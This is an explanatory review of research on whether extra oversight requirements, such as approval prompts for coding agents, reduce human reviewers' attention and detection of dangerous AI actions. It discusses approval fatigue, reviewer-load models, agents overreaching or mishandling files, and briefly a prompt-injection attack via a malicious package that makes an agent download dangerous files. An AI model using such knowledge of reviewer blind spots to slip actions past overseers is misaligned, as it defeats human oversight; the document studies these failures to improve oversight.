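# Does adding oversight requirements reduce the attention human reviewers give to AI outputs?

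## What oversight requirements ask of a reviewer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watching what an AI system produces or does and stepping in when something is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they judge it by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies build it into their products. An oversight requirement is any legal, company or product rule that requires a person to check, approve, document or be able to stop something an AI system does. The reviewer is the person who does the check.

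A software developer who works with a coding agent becomes a reviewer dozens of times a day. The agent is a program that writes code, edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to a lot of clicking on "approve" and then to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began to hand most of these decisions to an automated check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent is also trying to get work done with it while supervising it.

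Even an attentive developer can't judge some prompts from what they display. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user preferred the risk to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports belong to both groups. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

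*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already finds signs of strain where people must approve each of an agent's actions, yet the natural response to a mishap is to require another check. The open questions are whether adding oversight requirements reduces the attention reviewers give to AI outputs and, if it does, whether more faults get through.

### Items, steps, reviewers and capacity

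"More oversight" can mean four things for reviewers. A requirement can add items to review, for example by making an agent ask before it reads a file as well as before it changes one. It can add steps to each item, such as a written reason for every approval. It can add reviewers, so that a colleague must also approve the same command. Or it can add capacity, meaning staff, time or training. Real rules often combine these, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they argue about them.

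Suppose the developer has an hour a day for review. That allows three minutes per request if there are twenty requests, and one minute if there are sixty. If there are still twenty but each approval now requires a justification that takes a minute to write, two minutes remain for examining each command. Adding requests or steps therefore reduces the time for examining each command, unless someone adds review capacity or the developer takes time from other work.

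Besides taking time, a required step can make reviewers less attentive. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, plausibly because they could avoid the extra work by letting errors pass. Not every step creates this problem. For example, if developers must open the affected file before approving a change, the step takes time, but they spend that time on the work under review.

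Adding a second reviewer doesn't shorten the developer's hour, but it may change how the developer uses it, since each reviewer can count on the other to catch a problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring case, they noticed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two formally designated overseers. This was a paper exercise that didn't measure the effect, and the opposite could happen, because someone who knows that a colleague will read the same command may take more care. The second review also takes up the colleague's time. If both people must check all 100 commands, the team does 200 checks, and the colleague has 100 more items to review.

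Greater reviewing capacity can offset a heavier load. Gaube and colleagues list time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues propose training, enforced breaks, shifts and task rotation. If a rule doubles both the number of items and the number of staff reviewing them, each item can get as much attention as before.

### One hundred commands

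To judge whether a reviewer has stopped paying attention, people usually cite the approval rate. In a hypothetical example, four developers each review the same 100 commands, 2 of which are dangerous.

| Developer | Dangerous commands refused (of 2) | Safe commands refused (of 98) | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| Refuses one safe command | 2 | 1 | 97% | 100% |
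| Misses one danger | 1 | 2 | 97% | 50% |
| Misses both dangers | 0 | 3 | 97% | 0% |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous items that the reviewer catches. A refusal is an override because the developer rejects what the agent proposed. Overrides can be right or wrong, and the developer who misses both dangers makes three wrong ones. In a hospital, where software warns a doctor about a prescription, the override is the doctor's dismissal of the warning. A false alarm is a warning or request for review about an item that turns out to be fine, so all four developers face 98 of them, whatever they answer. Psychologists also use "false alarm" when an observer reports a target that isn't there, which in the table corresponds to refusing a safe command.

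Three of the four developers approve 97% of what they see, yet their detection rates range from 100% to 0%. Users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many people approve by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users review prompts carefully. If ten of every hundred commands were dangerous, a user who refused only three would catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If two were dangerous, the same user might have caught both, or might have refused three commands at random, which would miss both dangerous ones about 94% of the time.

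Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people review plans more carefully, though plans may also deserve rejection more often, and users can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach. Better evidence comes from planting commands known to be dangerous and counting how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands.

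Even the detection rate is not enough on its own. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) stress in *Beyond detection rate* that it depends on both the ability to tell good items from bad and the willingness to report a bad one. A developer who refuses every command detects every dangerous one but is no use as a reviewer, so the table also has a column for safe commands refused.

### What might weaken a review

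"Approval fatigue" is a decline in how reviewers respond to approval requests, and "alert fatigue" is the same decline in response to warnings. Neither term specifies a cause. Several mechanisms could cause the decline, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest way added requirements could reduce attention is by leaving reviewers less time per item. If lack of time is the problem, detection should fall as soon as the load rises, as much for the first item of the morning as for the last, and recover when reviewers have more time again. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with a time limit on half of the images. Without AI help, the experts did worse under the time limit.

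If reviewers tire over a session, their performance should instead worsen with time on task and improve after a pause, even if the time per item never changes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals caught fewer of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, feedback on performance, or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Since a telephone call could help, monotony may be a better explanation than fatigue. Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell signals apart, become less ready to report them, or stop looking for stretches of the watch.

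Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe it as involuntary and outside awareness. They followed 102 students who installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and were told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos. At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning refused 55%, and those whose warning kept changing in appearance refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, so long sessions or a heavy workload can't explain the drop.

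Habituation therefore follows a distinctive pattern. A person's response to a warning depends on how often they have seen it, partly recovers after a day without it, and holds up better when the warning looks different. Researchers who study animals use a similar test. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats slowed down at a task that switched on a light, then sped up again once the light came from the other end of the chamber, which tired rats would not have done.

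The prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers in the original experiments missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, so misses rise and mistaken reports usually fall. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no consistent change, and being a professional made no significant difference. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few developers ever get such feedback.

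This matters for rules that add items, because extending review from suspicious commands to all commands makes dangerous ones rarer among those reviewed, even if each command gets as much time as before. Extra time may not help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one group tried seven remedies, and neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but they also led to more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), planting known targets and giving feedback also improved detection, but mainly for targets of the planted kind. These findings all come from visual search, which is a different task from reading code.

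Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag and acting on its bad advice. The signs of automation bias are that people's errors match the machine's and that they do worse with wrong advice than with none. Measuring it therefore requires knowing how people perform unaided. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists judge the same images alone and then, after a two-week gap, with AI estimates. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. Overall, the AI estimates improved the pathologists' work.

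Finally, a reviewer may decide that looking closely isn't worth the effort. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from agents. How closely practitioners look depends on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and what the action could do. Someone who has watched an agent behave well for months, and who can undo its changes, may be right to skim. If reviewers skim by choice, they should pay more attention when the stakes or rewards rise, even without a rest or a redesigned prompt, and they should focus on the items that look risky.

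The causes of reduced attention are hard to separate. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward diminishes the prevalence effect, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that attributes much of the decline in vigilance over a session to motivation and effort rather than lost perception. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, but that check would detect fatigue, habituation and a decision to skim alike, and probably also a developer who has become faster with practice.

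### Attention per item and faults caught

Even if one of these mechanisms reduces the attention each item gets, the whole system may still catch more. Suppose an automatic filter sends the developer 10 of the 100 commands, including one of the two dangerous ones, and the other dangerous command runs without review. If the developer catches 90% of the dangerous commands they review, the system stops an average of 0.9 per hundred commands. If a new rule sends all 100 to the developer and the detection rate falls to 60%, the system stops an average of 1.2, even though the developer reviews each command less carefully. The new rule causes the system to stop fewer dangerous commands only if the detection rate falls below 45%.

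*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide when an agent must ask for permission. One sends five requests, and the reviewer reads each with care. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer approves a malicious action without scrutiny. The paper concludes that the safest rate of escalation, meaning how often a system sends an item to a person instead of letting it pass automatically, is lower than escalating everything. This illustration assumes that the first guard included the malicious action among its five requests, since a reviewer can't stop an action they never see.

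Sending reviewers fewer requests does not guarantee that they examine each one more carefully. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote standing rules about what an agent could do without asking and what needed their approval. They then saw fewer prompts about overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user wanted, than people who used the other designs, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 that went ahead under the participants' own rules, people approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. Only people whose rules had left that kind of decision open saw the prompts, so they may have been more willing to approve the actions from the start.

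## Models of a reviewer with limited attention

The filter example assumed that the developer's detection rate falls to 60% when all 100 commands need review. Several researchers have tried to derive such a figure from assumptions about the reviewer. In some models the reviewer runs out of time, in others the reviewer tires, and in others the reviewer decides that looking closely isn't worth the effort. In all of them, detection can fall as the review load rises, but they differ on when it falls and what would restore it.

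### Running out of time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reduces the time problem to one inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. The developer with an hour a day has just enough time to review 20 requests at three minutes each. With 60 requests, V × L is three hours, but C is still one hour. A rule that adds items raises V, a rule that adds steps raises L, and hiring reviewers raises C.

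Once the load exceeds capacity, the reviewer can do only C/(V × L) of the required work, which here is one third. The developer can review 20 requests properly and approve the other 40 without checking them, spend one minute on each of the 60, or let a queue build up. Naito treats the first two options alike, because both lower the share of all faults that the developer catches.

Reviewing every request briefly and reviewing a few carefully can catch very different shares of the faults. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes checking with a curve from search theory. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), so each minute adds less than the one before. Suppose three minutes are enough to find 90% of faults, which puts κ at about 1.3, and a developer has an hour to review 60 requests. Spending one minute on each request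 catches about 54% of the faults. Spending three minutes on each of 20 requests chosen at random catches 30%, because those requests contain only about a third of the faults. Reviewing everything briefly therefore catches more unless the developer has a good way of choosing the 20. A filter that chose them would have to keep about 60% of the faults to do as well.

This depends on the first minute being useful, and it may not be. Naito divides the time per item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement an output contains, and so which standard to judge it by. Judgment is evaluating the output, and response is what follows, such as writing a reasoned rejection. If a developer needs a full minute just to work out what a command is for, spending one minute on each command catches nothing, and reading 20 properly is better even if they are chosen at random.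 Naito doesn't expect triage to take less time as AI improves, because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of output.

An overloaded team may not notice a problem, since the faults it knows about are mostly the ones its reviewers catch. Suppose 2% of items are faulty. A team that reviews 1,000 items and catches 90% of the faults finds 18 and misses 2. If the volume triples and the detection rate drops to 30%, the team still finds 18 but misses 42. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that it can begin long before a specific failure gets through.

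Naito's main result is that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the starting margin. For example, if a team has twice the capacity it needs and hires nobody, a load growing by 30% a year reaches that capacity in 2.6 years. Doubling the capacity delays this by another 2.6 years. Naito therefore prefers limiting submissions over relying on hiring alone.

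Naito's argument is about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and the institution doesn't control the volume. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The argument fits less well for a company that runs coding agents, because the company decides how many to run. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, although patent examiners do seem to become more lenient when they get less time per application. Naito allows that fatigue can reduce C, but doesn't model how.

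### A reviewer who tires

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* supplies a formula for this. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of stopping a dangerous action that comes up for review. It depends on the load, meaning how many actions the guard has escalated so far:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is now a number of reviews, whereas Naito's C is an amount of time. With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 50% at the 50th action and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

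Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard escalated every action at or above a threshold. Turan counts letting a forbidden action run as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. With those weights and a perfect reviewer, the best guard escalates almost every action. When the reviewer can tire, the guard that lets the least danger through escalates fewer actions.

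| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer can reliably handle 25 actions, the best guard still sends them about 80, because the risk scores are poor at separating dangerous actions from safe ones in this set. So the model doesn't support always keeping the load within the reviewer's capacity.

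These percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve's slope of 0.02, floor of 0.2 and perfect start without data on people, and offers the result as a reason to run a study with people. Turan also tested how far reviewers agree on what is risky, but the three "reviewers" were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan used one person's labels for the table. The actions are few and deliberately hard, and 83 of them, about two thirds, count as dangerous, whereas most of what a coding agent asks permission for is probably routine.

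The formula is more useful for working out what a cut in the load has to achieve. Suppose C = 25 and there are 100 actions, with the dangerous ones scattered at random. The reviewer catches all the dangerous actions among the first 25, 59% on average among the next 40, and 20% among the last 35, which comes to about 56% overall.

Now suppose a filter passes only 50 of the actions to the reviewer. The same calculation gives 43.5 out of 50, so the reviewer catches 87% of the dangerous actions they see, but none of those in the other 50. The filter helps only if it passes on more than about 64% of all dangerous actions, since 87% of 64% is roughly 56%, the share caught without a filter. A random filter passes on half of them, so the reviewer catches only about 44% of the total, even though each action under review gets much better attention.

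| Actions reviewed (of 100) | Dangers caught among those reviewed | Share of all dangers the filter must keep to match full review | Share a random cut keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | – | – |
| 75 | 67% | 82% | 75% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% | 50% |
| 25 | 100% | 56% | 25% |

If the number of actions is cut only slightly, the filter has to do just slightly better than chance, but if it is cut to 25, a quarter of the total, the filter must keep more than half of the dangerous actions.

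In this model, cutting actions from the review queue at random never helps. The reviewer's reliability never drops below 20%, so they still have some chance of catching a danger in each action added to the end of the queue. Fatigue therefore makes extra oversight harmful only when the added actions are safer than those already in the queue and push the dangerous ones further back, so that the reviewer reaches them when tired.

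The thresholds also depend on the assumptions. If each review beyond the 25th lowered the chance of catching a danger by one percentage point instead of two, a filter that halves the load would have to keep about 76% of the dangers rather than 64%. The formula also has no term for recovery. If a break fully restored the reviewer, two batches of 50 would catch 87% of the dangers without any filter.

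### A reviewer who weighs the effort

In Lijo's model, the reviewer never tires. An AI draft is faulty with probability q. A fault takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to repair, and a missed fault takes someone c minutes to clean up later. The reviewer chooses the checking time that minimizes the expected total time spent on checking, repair and clean-up. If q is below κ/(c − R), the best choice is not to check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so this threshold is about 0.85%.

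Above this threshold, checking time rises with the logarithm of the fault rate. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft and catches 92% of the faults. If 1% are faulty, the reviewer spends less than a minute on each and catches 15%. In both cases, about 0.85 faulty drafts in every hundred get through. A manager who saw review times and the detection rate fall this far would probably blame fatigue, even though the team lets through no more faulty drafts than before.

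Added requirements can still reduce the number of faults caught in this model. Suppose a rule sends the reviewer 100 suspicious drafts, 10 of them faulty. With the same figures as before, the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each draft and catches about nine of the faults. A stricter rule then adds 900 sound drafts that look just like the first 100. The fault rate is now 1%, so the reviewer spends about 50 seconds on each draft and catches one or two of the ten faults. This resembles the prevalence effect, except that the reviewer has chosen to look less. The result also depends on the drafts looking alike. If the reviewer could recognise the original 100, they would still spend 12 minutes on each of those.

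The results so far assume that the reviewer knows the true fault rate. When that rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many faults. After counting the later losses from those faults, the reviewer is about 33 minutes worse off per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

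Lijo tested the account on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs of nine figures each against company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it had not looked at such a line.

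The AI reviewer departed from the model in one respect. It nearly always checked either everything or nothing, rather than checking a little less as the stated error rate fell. A larger limitation is that Lijo collected no data on people, and the AI reviewer's instructions stated the costs. People have to guess the cost of a missed fault, and often someone else bears it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how hard to check the result, based on personal rewards and effort. The employer has different gains and losses, so a worker can make a sensible choice that leaves the employer worse off, even without bias or fatigue. A small difference in ability can separate a worker who does the task by hand from one who hands it over and checks nothing. When Huang and colleagues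 add a limit on the worker's time, more workers hand tasks over unchecked, because they don't have time for the manual work and are too poor at checking for it to be worth the time. Rewarding workers for checks the employer can observe shrinks the range of cases in which AI lowers quality. A rule that requires a check doesn't change the worker's incentives unless someone enforces it.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds learning. A person's belief about the AI determines whether they check its output, and the outcome then changes that belief. Someone who has stopped checking may never find out that an output was wrong, so their trust could keep growing when it shouldn't.

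### When the quality of review is an assumption

To decide how much of an agent's work people should review, a company needs to estimate how accurate the review is. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *READY or Not* how much depends on that estimate. They had 16 AI agents answer 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold counted as going to a human reviewer. No people reviewed these answers, so the main analysis assumes that review gets 90% of cases right.

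If a share e of the cases goes to review, the reliability of the whole system is then a weighted average, (1 − e) × the agent's success rate on the cases it keeps + e × the reviewers' success rate. Suppose the agent gets 75% of its cases right and the company wants 80% overall. Reviewers who get 90% right need to see a third of the cases. At 85% they need to see half, and at 80% all of them.

The full analysis has the same pattern. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed success of review from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases that needed review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. The highest reliability target that any agent could meet while still handling some cases alone fell from at least 0.85, the top of the range tested, to 0.775. With the weaker reviewers, every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target.

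In these calculations the reviewers' success rate stays the same however many cases they get. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that it may vary with the threshold, because a stricter filter can leave reviewers with harder cases. If reviewers tire as Turan supposes, it would also vary with the number of cases. The company in the earlier example reviews a third of its cases and reaches 80% reliability. If it sends half of them to its reviewers instead, and they still get 90% right, reliability rises to 82.5%. If the extra load lowers their success rate to 80%, reliability falls to 77.5%, which is lower than before the company added reviews.

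The filter also matters here. Without review, the agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 agent needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the Sonnet 5 agent only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy each agent would need to meet the target. Reviewers would have to get 66% of their cases right for GPT-5.5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A company can test its own reviewers against these minimums, which seems more useful than assuming 90% accuracy.

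### Telling the models apart

Detection could decline over a session because the reviewer tires, or because a reviewer who is still fresh has learned from a run of sound items that the AI is reliable. But the models predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Shortage of time | Fatigue | Weighing the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items, same time for each | No change | Detection falls late in the queue | No change, unless the extra items alter beliefs about the AI |
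| Less time for each item | Detection falls throughout | No change | Detection falls if the limit is tighter than the reviewer's own choice |
| A rest, with no news about the AI | No change | Detection recovers | No change |
| News that the AI errs more often than the reviewer thought | No change | No change | Detection rises |
| A higher personal cost for missing a fault | No change | No change | Detection rises |

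One experiment with people bears on the fourth row. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed in two of the tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and was correct in two. When a hidden fault came right after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The drop is too quick for fatigue to explain easily, but it could happen if people's belief in the agent's reliability rises after one good result. One of the 12 people interviewed before the experiment described something similar: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

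The evidence is thin, though. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks varied a great deal in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 39% of all hidden faults that came before a visible failure and 40% of all those that came after. Detection rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, whereas fatigue should have lowered it. But participants had seen their first-round results and had some practice by then, and six tasks may be too few to tire anyone.

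The participants also don't look like Lijo's well-informed reviewer. Two thirds of the agent's initial solutions were faulty, so a single correct one was a poor reason to relax. Lijo calculates that a reviewer whose break-even fault rate is 0.85% would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a fault before it made sense to stop. Participants lose very little by missing a fault in a laboratory, which might justify some of the skimming, but it wouldn't explain their confidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

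Approval logs alone are not enough to fit the models. To fit Turan's curve, a company would have to plant faults at random positions in a long queue, hold the time per item and the stated fault rate constant, and give some reviewers a break halfway. To estimate Lijo's κ, it would need detection rates at several fixed checking times. Lijo reports no such rates for people, only a version for the AI reviewer, which caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. To compare a filter with full review, a company also has to know what share of dangerous actions the filter lets past, which it can find out only by having people check a random sample of the actions that skipped review.

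## Experiments on reviewers who face many approval requests

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most approvals in Claude Code, and published an experiment on how people handle these approvals. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

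The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If every command had gone to both the check and the testers, detection would have risen only from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%.

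The test used clearly dangerous commands, which the check is designed to block. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused in the study, or how many the check would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. The closest figure to a false-alarm rate is from one customer, Gusto, where the check blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and reports that adopters on its business plans produce about 25% more code submissions with the automated check.

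Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on the study on his blog, finds it believable that people tire of confirming actions, but he describes an attack that would be much harder to recognise. Instructions in a malicious software package direct the agent to fetch some model files before it runs the tests. The command looks routine, but the files it downloads are dangerous. Willison doubts that any version of the automated check could stop this, and most people would probably approve the command too.

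### How much of the failure the load explains

Early in a session, the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, a relative drop of about 70%.

Yet the prompts that built up during the session explain only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If all the testers had done as well as the fresh ones, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes a reviewer who catches everything at first and never less than 20%, which is better than these testers did even when fresh.

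The 4% may understate the effect of load over a longer period. People who use coding agents at work could arrive at a study with a habit of approving, formed over thousands of earlier prompts, so their first minutes in a session may not show how someone who had seen few prompts would review. In the field experiment by Vance and colleagues, students' refusals of risky apps fell over three weeks, even though they saw fewer than five warnings per weekday. Anthropic does not report results by previous experience with agents, which would help to separate the effect of earlier prompts from the effect of prompts during the session.

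### Whether the fall over a session is real

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Suppose the prompt appeared 20 minutes into every session, when testers who read each command might have answered 20 prompts and testers who clicked through might have answered 60. The group with 50 or more earlier prompts would then consist of people who never read them, and its detection rate would be low even if nobody's attention had changed. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show each tester the dangerous prompt after a randomly chosen number of other prompts and make every session long enough to reach it.

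The late group may also be small. Since the average was 13.6%, at most about 28% of the testers, or about 300 people, can have been in a group that scored 5%, unless some of the others scored above 17%. A 5% score among 300 people is 15 refusals. But the late commands were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones, because the automated check blocked the same share however long the session had run.

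If the fall is real, several of the mechanisms described earlier could explain it. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Salerno and colleagues think someone who keeps approving may be tired, hurried or acting out of habit, without trusting the agent more. But a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic didn't report giving anyone a break, which could have helped distinguish tiredness from a change in expectations.

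Classic experiments on sustained attention support the idea that attention declines over a session, but they differ from reviewing permission prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An observer who looks away for a moment can miss a brief signal. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer answers it, so the testers who approved a dangerous command had it in front of them at the time.

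### Why fresh reviewers miss so much

The low starting point needs a different explanation from the decline, and it may lie in what the testers thought their job was. The students in the experiment by Vance and colleagues knew which permissions to refuse, and after three weeks of identical warnings they still refused 55% of the risky apps. Nobody told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. They were in a coding study, the permission prompts interrupted it, and the code belonged to someone else. Approving a command that would wreck a disposable test environment may have seemed harmless.

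The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too high or too low for ordinary work. This problem affects the comparison between early and late prompts less, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at what reviewers do when they miss a fault, in an experiment with 36 users of a coding agent. Participants had a light load and were told that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. The researchers reconstructed each attempt from messages to the agent, test runs and edits, and found that the 43 failures ended in five ways.

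| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a problem that the code didn't have | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Most of these people made some effort to check the agent's work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault. A test with cancelled charges wouldn't reveal it either, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to work out what could be wrong with this particular code.

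Participants who knew the programming language better fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Between 8% and 75% of participants fixed each fault, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

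Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, 62% against 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes: "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." The times don't prove that slower work leads to better detection, because a participant who finds a fault also has to correct the code and test it again.

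The improvement from the first round of three tasks to the second also came from better checks rather than more of them. About 92% of participants did some extra checking in the first round and 91% in the second. The share whose checks addressed a risk specific to the task rose from 50% to 63%, and the share who recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%. Their watches recorded a gradual decline in physical arousal over the session. In this experiment, people became calmer and caught more faults, but six tasks are far fewer than 50 permission prompts.

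Reviewers can also miss errors because of how the information is presented. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that had a large impact. Permission prompts can instead show too little, as in the reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where they show a short command and nothing about its effects. Neither problem gets worse over the day, and sending fewer requests would not solve either one.

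### When dangerous items are rare

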